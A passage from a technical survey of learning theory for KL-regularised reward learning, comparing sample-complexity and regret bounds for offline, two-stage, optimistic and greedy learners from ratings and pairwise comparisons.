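per unit of error. This expression determines how heavily a squared error at each response counts towards the gap. For χ² the second derivative is 1, so errors count in proportion to π_ref, which is exactly how the data are distributed. For reverse KL they count t times as much, and for forward KL t² times as much. The known upper bounds follow the same pattern. The last column of the table takes a one-in-a-million response with reward 1 when everything else has reward 0, and gives its probability under the optimal policy for η = 5.

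| Penalty | Weight relative to π_ref | Upper bound for unrelated rewards | Optimal chance of the rare response |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 1 | ηSA/ε | 0.0006% |
| Reverse KL | t | ηSAC⋆/ε | 0.015% |
| Forward KL | t² | ηSAC⋆²/ε | 80% |

Qingyue Zhao and colleagues proved the χ² result for every f whose second derivative is at least some α > 0. A plain least-squares fit is enough, with no pessimism and no coverage assumption, and the number of ratings is of order η · log N_R/(αε). They gave a lower bound of the same order. (The algorithm box in the paper adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which must be a slip.)

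Coverage still matters if developers switch to χ². The χ² bound is small partly because, at a given η, the χ² optimum stays closer to the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, it never gives a response more than 1 + η times as often as the reference policy does, whereas reverse KL allows up to e^η times. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the better response 1% of the time, its reward is higher by 0.9, and η = 5. The reverse-KL optimum gives that response 48% of the time and the χ² optimum only 5.5%. Raising η to about 52 brings the χ² optimum up to 48% as well, and its bound is then of order 52/ε, compared with about 240/ε for reverse KL at η = 5. These figures don't show which penalty is better, because the two values of ε refer to different objectives. They do show that coverage affects the χ² bound through η, since a policy that gives some response C times as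 often as the reference needs an η of at least C − 1 under χ².

Forward KL, by contrast, mainly penalises a policy for nearly abandoning responses that the reference policy gives, and only lightly for concentrating on rare ones. Once η exceeds 1, C⋆ has no upper bound. In the table's example, C⋆ is about 800,000, and an offline learner would need around a million ratings to see the response that the optimal policy gives 80% of the time.

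*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave the first bounds of order 1/ε for forward-KL regularization. An earlier analysis by Aminian and colleagues had given 1/ε² under a local coverage condition. The new algorithm is also pessimistic, but the proof for KL-PCB doesn't carry over because the weighted average of the squared error may not fall along the path from R⋆ to R̂, even when R̂ lies below R⋆ everywhere.

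The replacement argument starts from two facts about the gap. It equals an explicit function of the ratios π̂/π⋆, and it is also at most the sum over responses of (R⋆ − R̂) · (π⋆ − π̂). A standard inequality from convex analysis (Fenchel-Young) splits twice this sum into the gap itself plus a term that contains only the reward error. Moving the gap to the other side leaves

gap ≤ 2η · Σ π_ref(a) · (π⋆(a)/π_ref(a))² · (R⋆(a) − R̂(a))².

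Pessimism in the last step keeps the error term quadratic. With structure among the rewards, the bound becomes ηC⋆D⋆² · log N_R/ε.

The matching lower bound is of order ηSA/ε. It uses a uniform reference policy, so it confirms the dependence on ε, η, S and A but not the powers of C⋆. It is still open whether forward KL needs C⋆². The 1/ε rate has the same limit as for reverse KL, in that a weak enough penalty provably brings back the 1/ε² rate when there are two responses.

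### What a second round buys

The offline lower bound and the bound for TMPS rest on different coverage assumptions. The lower bound, ηC · log N_R/ε, is for the class of problems where the reference policy covers the optimal policy up to a factor C. The bound for TMPS, (η²D² + η/ε) · log N_R, assumes that the reference data determine the reward at every response. Comparing them fairly requires applying both to the same problem.

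The hard offline problem with a single prompt is a useful example because D² equals C there. The table uses η = 20 and C = 100, and omits constants and the factor log N_R.

| ε | Offline minimum (ηC/ε) | TMPS (η²D² + η/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 40,400 |
| 0.01 | 200,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,000,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000,000 | 240,000 |

The second round gives no advantage at ε = 1/η, but its advantage grows towards a factor of C as ε shrinks. This growth is slower than the order-of-growth bounds suggest. If each rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, simple averages need about 63,000 ratings in one round and 13,000 in two for ε = 0.001, a reduction by a factor of five rather than the 33 suggested by the bounds. For ε = 0.0001 the reduction is about fifteenfold. As in the earlier two-response example, two rounds need fewer ratings because the rare response is rated more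 often.

The comparison reverses when the reference policy has rare responses that nobody wants. In the three-response example with η = 5, the useless third response makes D² a million, so the first stage of TMPS alone needs 25 million ratings, before constants and logarithms. KL-PCB needs on the order of 10,000 for ε = 0.001, because D⋆² is about 2. In this case, one round with pessimism gives a far better guarantee than two rounds without it. Ideally, the added term in a two-round method's sample bound would depend only on how well the reference policy covers the optimal one, but neither Theorem 3.8 nor Corollary 3.13 gives such a bound.

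## Can a learner that keeps adapting do without the coverage assumption?

TMPS changes its sampling policy only once, so its first batch must make the reward estimate roughly right everywhere. This is why its sample bound contains the data coverage coefficient D². A learner that refits after every rating can instead identify the responses whose rewards are still uncertain and try those next. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses this idea in an algorithm called KL-UCB. KL-UCB's guarantee does not depend on the reference policy's coverage, but its bound is multiplied by the eluder dimension, a measure of the reward class. Wang and colleagues show that an even simpler learner avoids both the coverage coefficient and the eluder dimension, but its bound has a factor of e^(2η) instead.

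### From regret to a number of samples

Both results bound regret. The learner can turn such a bound into a guarantee for a single policy by averaging its T policies, instead of picking one at random as in the first section. Expected reward is linear in the policy and the KL divergence is convex, so the averaged policy has a gap of at most Reg(T)/T.

If the regret is at most c · log T, the gap is at most ε once T reaches (c/ε) · log T. For c = 10 and ε = 0.001, that takes about 117,000 rounds, nearly twelve times c/ε, which is 10,000. Sample complexities of order c/ε omit this logarithmic factor.

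The conversion works only in one direction. TMPS needs few samples, but its regret can grow in proportion to the length of its second batch.

### The eluder dimension

D² compares each response with data from the reference policy. The eluder dimension compares it with whatever the learner has seen so far. For a prompt x and a response a, define the uncertainty U(x, a) by

U(x, a)² = the largest value of [R(x, a) − R′(x, a)]² / (λ + Σ [R(xᵢ, aᵢ) − R′(xᵢ, aᵢ)]²).

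The sum runs over past rounds, the maximum is over all pairs of reward functions R and R′ in the class, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the ratio finite at the start. U is large when two reward functions agree on the past data but differ on this response, so the learner may not yet be able to predict its rating.

The eluder dimension d_R is the largest possible sum of min(1, U²) over any sequence of T prompts and responses. Russo and Van Roy's original 2013 definition counts only how often surprises occur, while this one also accounts for their size.

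Suppose one prompt has K responses whose rewards are unrelated, and λ = 1. A response with n ratings then has U² = 1/(1 + n), so it adds 1 to the total the first time the learner tries it, 1/2 the second time and 1/3 the third. The total is largest, at roughly K · log(T/K), when all responses get the same number of ratings. For five responses and 5,000 rounds, this maximum is about 37. A response that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts raises D² to a million, but it adds no more to the total than any other response.

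With structure in the rewards, the eluder dimension can be much smaller than the number of responses. Let the reward be θ · φ(x, a), a weighted sum of d known features. If the learner has a thousand ratings of responses with features (1, 0), it can predict the reward of a response with features (0.5, 0) accurately, even if it has never seen that response. A response with features (0, 1) is still a complete surprise. In general,

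U(x, a)² ≤ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ,

where Σ adds up φφᵀ over the past data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The right-hand side is small once the learner has explored the direction of φ. There are only d independent directions, and surprises in each of them shrink as ratings accumulate, so d_R is of order d · log T even with millions of possible responses.

### KL-UCB

In each round, KL-UCB does the following.

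1. Fit a reward function R̂ by least squares to all the ratings so far.
2. Add a bonus b(x, a) = min(1, β · U(x, a)) to the estimated reward of every response.
3. Answer the next prompt by sampling from the Gibbs policy of R̂ + b, and obtain a rating.

The width β satisfies β² = 16 · log(N_R T/δ). The theorem gives this value for β, but the proof uses it for β². With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate R̂ is within b of the true reward R⋆ at every prompt and response in every round, so the inflated reward R̂ + b never falls below R⋆. Adding b follows the long-standing bandit principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". KL-PCB, the offline algorithm of the previous section, subtracts a similar allowance.

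In an earlier example, the reference policy gave the better response only 1% of the time, that response's reward was 0.9 higher, and η was 5. Suppose the learner has many ratings of the common response, so its inflated reward has fallen to 0.1, but none of the rare one, so its inflated reward is still 1. The Gibbs policy then gives the rare response 48% of the time, so the learner soon finds out how good it is.

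If the reference policy gave that response only once in a million attempts, the same bonus would raise its probability to about 0.009%, and the learner might not see it for 10,000 rounds. But the optimal policy would use the response just as rarely, so the learner would lose very little from the delay.

### Why optimism replaces coverage

The inflated reward R̂ + b has error Δ = R̂ + b − R⋆. By the squared-error bound, the gap is at most η · E_f[Δ²], where the expectation is under the Gibbs policy of f, an unknown reward function between R⋆ and R̂ + b. TMPS needed coverage because its learner could not sample from this policy.

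When the learner is optimistic, Δ is never negative, and the argument for KL-PCB runs in reverse. Along the path from R⋆ to R̂ + b, the Gibbs policy shifts towards the responses with the largest errors, so the average squared error goes up instead of down. It is therefore largest at the end of the path, where the policy is the learner's own policy π_t, and

gap ≤ η · E_π_t[Δ²] ≤ 4η · E_π_t[b²].

The last step holds because Δ is at most 2b. The relevant policy here is π_t, which produces the next rating, whereas for KL-PCB it was π⋆, which a fixed dataset has to cover. A policy can have a large gap only if it often picks responses with a large bonus, and each such pick yields a rating that reduces the bonus.

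Adding up the rounds, the squared bonuses total at most β² times the eluder dimension, so

regret is of order η · d_R · log(N_R T/δ).

Earlier analyses of optimistic learners summed the bonuses themselves instead of their squares, which gives regret of order √T.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives one step less care than it needs. The eluder dimension limits the total surprise from the responses the learner samples, but the regret bound contains the expected surprise in each round, and the two totals could differ by chance. Wang and colleagues show that, with high probability, the expected total is at most about 1.6 times the eluder dimension plus a multiple of log(1/δ), so the result still holds.

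Converted to samples, the bound is of order η · d_R · log N_R/ε. The table compares it with the bound for TMPS on three problems from earlier sections, each with a single prompt and ε = 0.001. Both columns omit constants and the factor log N_R. The last column also takes d_R to be the number of responses, which leaves out a factor of log T.

| Problem | D² | TMPS (η²D² + η/ε) | KL-UCB (η · d_R/ε) |
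|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely responses, η = 5 | 5 | 5,125 | 25,000 |
| Two responses, one with a reference probability of 1%, η = 20 | 100 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Three responses, one useless and one in a million, η = 5 | 1,000,000 | 25,005,000 | 15,000 |

KL-UCB has a much smaller bound than TMPS when a rare response makes D² very large. When coverage is good, TMPS has the smaller bound, because D² only adds a term that stays fixed as ε shrinks, while d_R multiplies the 1/ε term in KL-UCB's bound.

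The constants in the KL-UCB regret bound are large. A learner that always plays the reference policy has regret of at most η/8 per round. With five unrelated responses and δ = 0.05, the KL-UCB bound falls below that learner's bound only after roughly three million rounds. The bonus is also hard to compute for a neural network because it requires searching over pairs of reward functions.

The same paper extends the method to problems with H successive steps, such as conversations where one reply affects the next prompt. Its proof replaces the optimal policy with the learned one, one step at a time, so the loss in value from each replacement has the same form as the gap in a bandit problem. The regret is still logarithmic in T, but with an extra factor of H². The learner also needs a function class that can represent expected future rewards as well as immediate ones.

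### Logarithmic regret without gaps between rewards

Logarithmic regret was known long before KL regularisation. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that even a good learner in an ordinary bandit has regret of order log T as the number of rounds T grows, and in 2002 Auer and colleagues showed that the UCB1 algorithm achieves this order after any finite number of rounds. But both results depend on the gap between the best reward and the others. If the mean rewards of two responses differ by g, the learner must try the worse one about log(T)/g² times to be confident that it is worse. It loses g each time, so its total regret is about log(T)/g.

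Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this regret comes to 138 for a difference of 0.1 and 1,380 for a difference of 0.01. It peaks at roughly 3,700, when the difference is about 0.004. It falls for smaller differences, because even a learner that always picks the worse response loses only g per round. The worst-case regret grows like √T, up to logarithms.

Under a KL penalty, the logarithm comes instead from summing 1/t over the rounds, and it does not depend on how much the two responses differ. If balanced ratings of the two responses keep arriving, the calculation from an earlier section gives an expected gap of at most η/(8t) after t of them. Over T rounds, the total is therefore at most about (η/8) · (1 + log T). For η = 5 and a million rounds, this bound is about 9, whether the responses differ by 0.1 or by 0.004.

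### One prompt with K unrelated responses

For K responses with unrelated rewards, both d_R and log N_R are of order K · log T, so the general bound for KL-UCB becomes ηK² · log²T. Ji and colleagues show that one factor of K comes from the analysis. Their version of KL-UCB gives a response with N ratings a bonus of √(2 · log(TK/δ)/N) and caps the inflated reward at 1. This bonus covers only the error in each response's average rating, so it contains log(TK/δ) instead of log N_R.

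This gives the upper bound mentioned earlier, which is of order ηK · log²T for η up to √(T/K) and of order √(KT), up to logarithms, for larger η. They also prove a lower bound. For η up to √(T/K), it is of order ηK · log(T/(η²K)), which is ηK · log T when η is well below √(T/K). For larger η, it is of order √(KT), up to a logarithm. The table uses K = 10 and η = 5 and omits constants and the logarithms of K and 1/δ.

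| Rounds T | Lower bound, ηK · log(T/(η²K)) | Upper bound, ηK · log²T | Bound without η, √(KT · log T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 184 | 4,240 | 960 |
| 1,000,000 | 415 | 9,540 | 11,800 |
| 100,000,000 | 645 | 17,000 | 136,000 |

The squared logarithm offsets most of the benefit for many rounds. At 10,000 rounds the bound for an ordinary bandit is still smaller, and the logarithmic bound becomes clearly smaller only after several million rounds.

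#### The peeling argument

The upper bound starts from the inequality that gave KL-UCB its guarantee. The squared bonus of a response is proportional to 1/N, so the regret is at most of order η · log(TK/δ) times

X = Σ E[1/N(a)],

where the sum runs over rounds, N(a) is the number of earlier ratings of response a (or 1 if there are none), and each expectation is over the learner's policy in that round.

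If we replace each expectation with the value for the response actually sampled, each response contributes roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., so the sum is of order K · log T. For a high-probability guarantee, we must also bound the difference between X and this realised total, which is zero on average but can be large by chance.

The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality uses only that each term is between 0 and 1 and allows a deviation of order √T, which would be much larger than the logarithm. Freedman's sharper inequality allows a deviation of about the square root of the total variance. This variance is at most X, but X is random and is the quantity we want to bound.

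Ji and colleagues get round this by peeling. They consider the ceilings 2, 4, 8 and so on up to T, which makes about 20 ceilings for a million rounds. For each, they apply Freedman's inequality to the rounds before the running total exceeds the ceiling, which limits the deviation to about the square root of the ceiling. All of these statements hold together with high probability, because there are so few of them. They can then pick the lowest ceiling above the actual value of X, which gives

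X ≤ K · log T + √X,

up to constants and smaller terms. For K = 10 and a million rounds, K · log T is 138, and the inequality forces X below about 150. A deviation of √T would have given 1,138.

Wang and colleagues' argument comparing expected and realised surprises seems to give the same conclusion more directly, without peeling. It applies to any terms between 0 and 1, and it would bound X by about 1.6 · K · log T plus a multiple of log(1/δ).

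#### The lower bound and the missing logarithm

The textbook lower bound for bandits uses a problem in which one unknown response among K is slightly better than the rest. This construction gives a weak bound under a strong KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. The optimal policy gives each response a probability of about 1/K, so overlooking a response that is better by g adds only about ηg²/K to the regret per round, and the resulting lower bound is of order η, with no factor of K. This is why the hard problems of Ji and colleagues, described earlier, have many uncertain rewards at once.

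After t rounds, the learner cannot reliably detect reward differences of order √(K/t), and its mistakes add regret of order ηK/t in that round. Summing this regret over rounds would give the logarithm if one problem stayed hard throughout, but the hardest difference shrinks as t grows, while any one problem's rewards stay fixed. The proof therefore draws each uncertain reward uniformly from a fixed interval. At any round t, this interval can be divided into pairs of values about √(K/t) apart, which the learner cannot yet distinguish. The same random problem is thus hard in every round from η²K to T, and the sum of ηK/t over those rounds is ηK · log(T/(η²K)).

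This leaves a factor of log T between the upper and lower bounds. Ji and colleagues suspect it comes from requiring a high-probability guarantee. The bonus has to be wide enough to hold in all T rounds at once, which puts log T into its square. They suggest that analysing expected regret might remove the factor, perhaps for MOSS, a 2009 algorithm whose worst-case regret in ordinary bandits is of order √(KT) with no extra logarithm. Nobody has yet done this analysis, so the lower bound may instead be the one that needs improving.

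### Greedy sampling

Wang and colleagues study what happens without the bonus. After each rating, the learner refits R̂ by least squares and samples its answer to the next prompt from the Gibbs policy of R̂. This is called greedy sampling. It can fail badly in an ordinary bandit, because the learner may settle on a poor response and never try the others again. Under a KL penalty, the Gibbs policy still gives every response some probability.

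How much probability follows from the comparison of Gibbs policies in the proof for TMPS, where reward functions within u of each other gave policies within a factor e^(2ηu). Rewards between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart, so for any two Gibbs policies of such rewards,

π₁(a|x) ≤ e^(2η) · π₂(a|x) for every prompt and response.

The policy of the unknown f in the squared-error bound is a Gibbs policy, and so is every policy the learner has played. The past data therefore always cover f's policy with a coefficient of at most e^(2η), whatever the reference policy is. Least squares keeps the squared error, averaged over the first t − 1 policies, at order log(N_R T/δ)/(t − 1). The gap in round t is then at most of order

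η · e^(2η) · log(N_R T/δ)/(t − 1),

and summing over rounds gives

regret of order η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N_R T/δ).

The eluder dimension does not appear in the bound. The bound also holds in each round separately, so the learner can output its latest policy without averaging.

A class with one good response hidden among many shows why a learner can sometimes ignore the eluder dimension. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely responses, of which at most one has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. There are only 1,001 candidate reward functions, so log N_R is 6.9, but d_R is at least 1,000 because each untried response might be the good one. For η = 1, the optimal policy gives the good response only 0.27% of the time, and a learner that never finds it has a gap of 0.0007. The untried responses that make d_R large therefore hardly affect the objective. For η = 10, however, the optimal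 policy gives the good response 96% of the time, and a learner that misses it has a gap of 0.31.

#### How large is e^(2η)?

The factor grows very quickly. Greedy sampling has a smaller regret bound than KL-UCB's general bound only when the eluder dimension d_R exceeds e^(2η) · log T. The last column of the table shows this threshold for T = 1,000,000.

| η | e^(2η) | Greedy sampling has the smaller bound if d_R exceeds |
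|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 102 |
| 3 | 403 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 485 million | 6.7 billion |

KL-UCB also has a regret bound of order √(d_R · T), up to logarithms, for every η. Wang and colleagues prove it by summing the bonuses themselves, as in an ordinary bandit. For d_R = 1,000 and a million rounds, greedy sampling therefore has the smallest bound for η up to about 2.1. From there to about 32, the logarithmic bound for KL-UCB is the smallest. For larger η the best bound stays at about 32,000, leaving out logarithms. (The paper's simulations also favour greedy sampling for small η and KL-UCB for large η.)

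This comparison uses the general bound for KL-UCB. For one prompt with K unrelated responses, log N_R is of order K · log T, so the bound for greedy sampling becomes ηe^(2η)K · log²T. The bound of Ji and colleagues is smaller by a factor of e^(2η), however small η is. Greedy sampling has an advantage over KL-UCB only in classes where d_R is much larger than one would expect from log N_R, such as the one with the hidden response.

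The factor e^(2η) is often far too pessimistic because it assumes the worst case, in which each past policy is as different as possible from f's policy. In the running example with η = 5, e^(2η) is about 22,000. Once the estimated difference between the two responses is within 0.2 of the truth, any two of the possible policies differ by at most a factor of about 4.2.

Some exponential growth with η does occur, though. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and ratings of 0 or 1. There is a 40% chance that the first rating of the better response is 0. Least squares then estimates its reward as 0, and once the learner has estimated the other reward as 0.5, it takes about 1 + e^(η/2) rounds on average to try the better response again. That is fewer than 3 rounds for η = 1, about 150 for η = 10, and more than 3 million for η =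 30, where the loss is about 0.1 per round. KL-UCB avoids this long wait because it still gives a large bonus to a response with a single rating. The example doesn't show whether the exponent has to be as large as 2η.

Adapting after every rating also matters less for sample complexity than for regret. A learner that collects a single batch of ratings on reference-policy responses needs on the order of ηe^η · log N_R/ε ratings, as the previous section showed. This is smaller than the greedy bound by a factor of e^η, which is about 20 for η = 3. A developer who only wants a good final policy therefore gets a better guarantee from the single batch. Greedy sampling is attractive when the responses go to real users, because the single-batch learner plays the reference policy throughout data collection and its regret grows in proportion to the number of ratings.

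The table lists the methods that learn from ratings. Every bound assumes that the true reward is in the learner's class and lies between 0 and 1. The bounds omit constants and all logarithms except log N_R.

| Method | Further assumption | Ratings for a gap of ε | Factor removed | Factor paid instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference-policy batch, least squares | None | ηe^η · log N_R/ε | Coverage coefficient | e^η |
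| TMPS | Finite D² | (η²D² + η/ε) · log N_R | Coverage in the 1/ε term | Added term η²D² · log N_R |
| KL-PCB (offline, pessimistic) | Data cover the optimal policy | ηD⋆² · log N_R/ε | Worst-case coverage D² | Coverage of the optimal policy, D⋆² |
| KL-UCB | Finite eluder dimension | ηd_R · log N_R/ε | Coverage coefficient | d_R |
| KL-UCB, sharper analysis | One prompt, K responses | ηK/ε | One of two factors of K | None, but it covers only one prompt |
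| Greedy sampling | None | ηe^(2η) · log N_R/ε | Coverage coefficient and d_R | e^(2η) |

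## What does learning from comparisons instead of ratings cost?

When people compare responses instead of rating them, the number of samples needed still scales as 1/ε. The main drawback is an extra factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible difference in reward between two responses. This factor is only about 2.7 at B = 1 but about 22,000 at B = 10.

### Rewards up to a constant

Comparisons reveal R⋆ only up to an unknown constant for each prompt, but, as noted earlier, that constant changes neither the Gibbs policy nor the gap, (η/2) · Var_f(Δ). Comparisons also measure the right quantity. If a policy π produces both responses independently, then

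E[(Δ(a₁) − Δ(a₂))²] = 2 · Var_π(Δ),

so a learner that predicts reward differences accurately on pairs from π has a small error variance under π.

Zhao and colleagues change the coverage coefficient to match. D² is now the smallest number for which every two reward functions R and R′ in the class have a shift b(x), between −B and B, such that

[R(x, a) − R′(x, a) − b(x)]² ≤ D² · E_x[Var_ref(R − R′)]

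for every prompt and every response that the reference policy can produce. (Read literally, the printed definition lets the shift depend on the response as well, which would make the left side zero. The shift has to be the same for all responses to a prompt.)

The new coefficient can be smaller than the one for ratings. For one prompt with K equally likely responses and unrelated rewards, it is K/2 instead of K. In the running example, it is 1 instead of 2.

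D² can also be far larger for comparisons than for ratings. In the earlier example with a single known feature and a one-in-a-million response, D² was about 4 for ratings. Comparing two common responses gives no information about the feature's weight, because their rewards are equal whatever the weight is. The learner has to wait for a pair that contains the rare response, so D² rises to about 250,000.

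### Two-stage sampling with pairs

TMPS follows the same steps for comparisons as for ratings, with two changes. In each batch, the sampling policy (first the reference policy, then the intermediate one) produces two responses to every prompt, and people pick the better one. The learner then fits the reward by maximum likelihood instead of least squares.

The argument for ratings carries over with small changes. The first batch makes the reward estimate accurate to within 1/η at every response, after a suitable shift for each prompt. Shifts don't affect Gibbs policies, so f's policy again gives no response more than e⁴ times its probability under the intermediate policy. A variance is also never larger than the mean squared distance from any fixed number. Measuring Δ from its mean under the intermediate policy therefore gives

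Var_f(Δ) ≤ e⁴ · Var_mid(Δ) = (e⁴/2) · E_mid[(Δ(a₁) − Δ(a₂))²],

and the second batch consists of exactly such pairs.

Theorem 4.7 of Zhao and colleagues gives the batch sizes for rewards between 0 and B:

m of order η²D² · e^B · log(N_R/δ), and n of order (η/ε) · e^B · log(N_R/δ).

With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the output policy's gap is then at most a constant times ε. This theorem has a factor of e^B where the one for ratings has B². At B = 1, B² is 1 and e^B is about 2.7. At B = 10, they are 100 and about 22,000. Under local coverage, the coefficient C multiplies the bound, as it did for ratings, and so does e^B.

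The printed theorem cites the coverage condition for ratings, but the intended condition must be the one for comparisons. In the one-feature example, a first batch sized for D² = 4 could easily end before any pair contained the rare response.

### The flat ends of the sigmoid

The factor e^B comes from the shape of the sigmoid. When the reward difference is near zero, a small change in it noticeably changes how often judges prefer the better response. But once the difference is large, the better response wins almost every time, and increasing the difference further hardly changes how often it wins.

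| Reward difference | Chance that the worse response wins | Slope of the sigmoid | Comparisons for a typical error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.20 | 127 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | 3,760 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 551,000 |

In each of the last two rows, the worse response wins only about 25 comparisons, and these upsets provide nearly all the learner's information about the size of the difference.

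The number of comparisons grows by a factor of about e^B. The number needed is proportional to the variance of one outcome divided by the square of the slope. The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better response wins, and for the sigmoid this equals the slope, so one power of the slope cancels. If the variance were constant, the factor would be e^(2B), but outcomes become less noisy as the better response wins more reliably.

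Theorists often write κ for the reciprocal of the smallest slope. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) notes that κ already exceeds 22,000 when rewards range from −5 to 5 (B = 10).

A developer can't avoid the problem by rescaling the rewards, because the Bradley-Terry model ties their scale to how consistently people choose. If 73% of judges prefer one response to another, the two rewards differ by 1. If a mathematics question has a single correct answer and judges almost never pick a wrong one, the rewards for right and wrong answers may well differ by 10.

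### Is the exponential factor necessary?

The lower bound for comparisons, Theorem 4.6, has no e^B factor, so the upper and lower bounds of Zhao and colleagues match only when B is constant. The problem they use to prove the lower bound has only small rewards, so it remains open whether a better method could remove e^B from the upper bound.

No method can remove it in general for the regularised objective, as a small change to the coin-toss problem shows. In the changed problem, the worse response to each prompt has a reward of 0, and the better one has a reward of about B, raised or lowered by a small δ according to the coin. The reference policy favours the worse response by odds of e^(ηB) to 1, so the optimal policy splits almost evenly between the two, as in the lopsided offline problem. A learner that gets the coin wrong loses an amount of order ηδ².

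Each comparison provides information of order e^(−B) · δ², so the learner needs on the order of e^B/δ² comparisons per prompt. Choosing δ² of order ε/η gives a lower bound of order η · e^B · log N_R/ε for small ε. The learner can't avoid this bound by choosing which responses to compare, because each prompt has only two.

The factor matters much less when the reference policy is balanced. For a prompt with two responses, large-sample theory puts the expected gap after n comparisons of one with the other at about

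(η/(2n)) · V/s,

where s is the slope at the true difference and V is p(1 − p) for the optimal policy's own choice. In the running example V is 0.197 and s is 0.247, so a gap of 0.001 takes about 2,000 comparisons, roughly four times as many as with 0-or-1 ratings. (If the reference policy produces both responses in each pair, half the pairs contain the same response twice, so the number of pairs doubles.)

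With a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the optimal policy chooses the better response as often as judges do. V then equals s, so the number of comparisons needed doesn't depend on the size of the difference. If the reference policy favours the worse response so strongly that the optimal policy chooses each response half the time, V is 1/4. In that case, with η = 1 and a difference of 10, reaching the same gap of 0.001 takes about 2.8 million comparisons.

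### Climbing in small steps

When the goal is raw reward, the learner can often avoid the flat part of the sigmoid by comparing good responses with each other. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and the reference policy usually gives a response with reward 0. Against the weak response, the good ones win 99.995% and 99.988% of the time. The learner would need about 28,000 comparisons for each before the difference between their win rates was as large as its typical error. If the learner compares the two good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and the difference from 50% is as large as its typical error after about four comparisons.

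Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) build an algorithm called SE-POPO on this idea in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. It runs in about B intervals. In each interval, one response in every pair comes from the learner's current policy, which changes after each comparison. The other comes from the sampler, a policy that stays fixed during the interval. The first interval uses the reference policy as its sampler, and each later interval uses the policy output by the previous one.

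Within an interval, a subroutine called POPO tries to maximise the learner's win rate against the sampler. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood, with a bonus for reward functions under which the learner's policy would have a high win rate, so it is again optimistic, but about win rates rather than rewards. In each round, the learner's response may have a lower win rate against the sampler's than the best response would. Over T rounds, these shortfalls add up to order √(dT), up to logarithms and a term for the KL penalty, where d is the number of features. The total has no e^B because comparisons measure win rates directly.

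As long as the sampler is much worse than the best response, the best response beats it almost every time. A policy with nearly the same win rate as the best response must also beat the sampler most of the time, so its reward exceeds the sampler's by at least a constant. If the learner's reward rises by 1 in each interval, it goes from 0 to 10 in ten intervals.

Once the sampler is good enough, a lemma converts win rates into rewards. If the learner's response has a reward at most 1 higher than the sampler's, its reward shortfall from the best response is at most 20B times its shortfall in win probability against the sampler. When the best response is only slightly better than the learner's, the sampler's response can't be far better than the learner's, so the sigmoid is steep in this range. When the best response is much better, the win probabilities differ by at least a constant, while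 the rewards differ by at most B.

The total is of order d · B⁷ · log N_R/ε² comparisons. SE-POPO's bound is therefore polynomial in B instead of exponential, but it keeps the classical 1/ε² rate. This rate is expected because the theorem measures the gap in raw reward and requires the weight of the KL penalty to shrink faster than 1/√T. That puts η above order 1/ε, where the penalty no longer improves the rate.

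The factor of B⁷ is also large. An analysis that divides by the slope multiplies the regret by e^B, and so the number of samples by e^(2B). At B = 5, B⁷ is about 78,000 and e^(2B) is about 22,000. At B = 10, B⁷ is 10 million and e^(2B) is about 485 million. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the pair. Bradley-Terry probabilities generally don't satisfy this assumption, although an appendix extends the result to broader classes.

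SE-POPO's bound doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound above. In that problem, a few comparisons show which response is better, and a learner that maximises only raw reward can stop there. The regularised learner must also estimate how much better it is, because the optimal policy depends on the exact difference in reward.

Other work on dueling bandits, in which a learner chooses pairs and sees only which option wins, reduces the dependence on κ by using the slope where the comparisons fall. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) describes a linear method by Di and colleagues that weights comparisons by their estimated slope and has no worst-case slope in its leading term. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) relies on self-concordance, a property of the sigmoid that prevents its slope from changing abruptly. It cites regret bounds of order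 √(T/κ), up to logarithms, in which a flatter curve lowers the regret. Regret of order √T corresponds to 1/ε² samples. A 1/ε bound without e^B for the regularised objective would have to exclude the lopsided problem above or include a coverage factor large enough to account for it.

### Greedy sampling with a reference response

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the simplest online learner to comparisons. In each round, the learner samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, and a judge compares them. The learner then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and adopts the Gibbs policy of the new estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the slope never falls below 0.197 and e^B is only a constant. With a wide range of rewards, the current policy's response would nearly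 always win, which is why Chen and colleagues warn against this kind of pairing.

Wu and colleagues prove regret of order e^η · d_BT · log(N_R T/δ), where d_BT is the eluder dimension for reward differences. Wang and colleagues trace the dependence on η through the proof and find ηe^(2η) in place of e^η. Their own theorem replaces d_BT by log T:

regret of order η · e^(2η) · log T · log(N_R T/δ),

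the same order as for greedy sampling with ratings.

A factor of e^η seems to be enough for comparisons, because one response in each pair always comes from the reference policy. Measure Δ from its mean under any past policy π_i. Since f's policy gives no response more than e^η times its reference probability,

Var_f(Δ) ≤ e^η · E[(Δ(a₁) − Δ(a₂))²],

with a₁ from π_i and a₂ from the reference policy. Those are the pairs the learner collected in round i, and averaging over past rounds gives the regret bound with e^η. At η = 3 this is a saving of a factor of 20.

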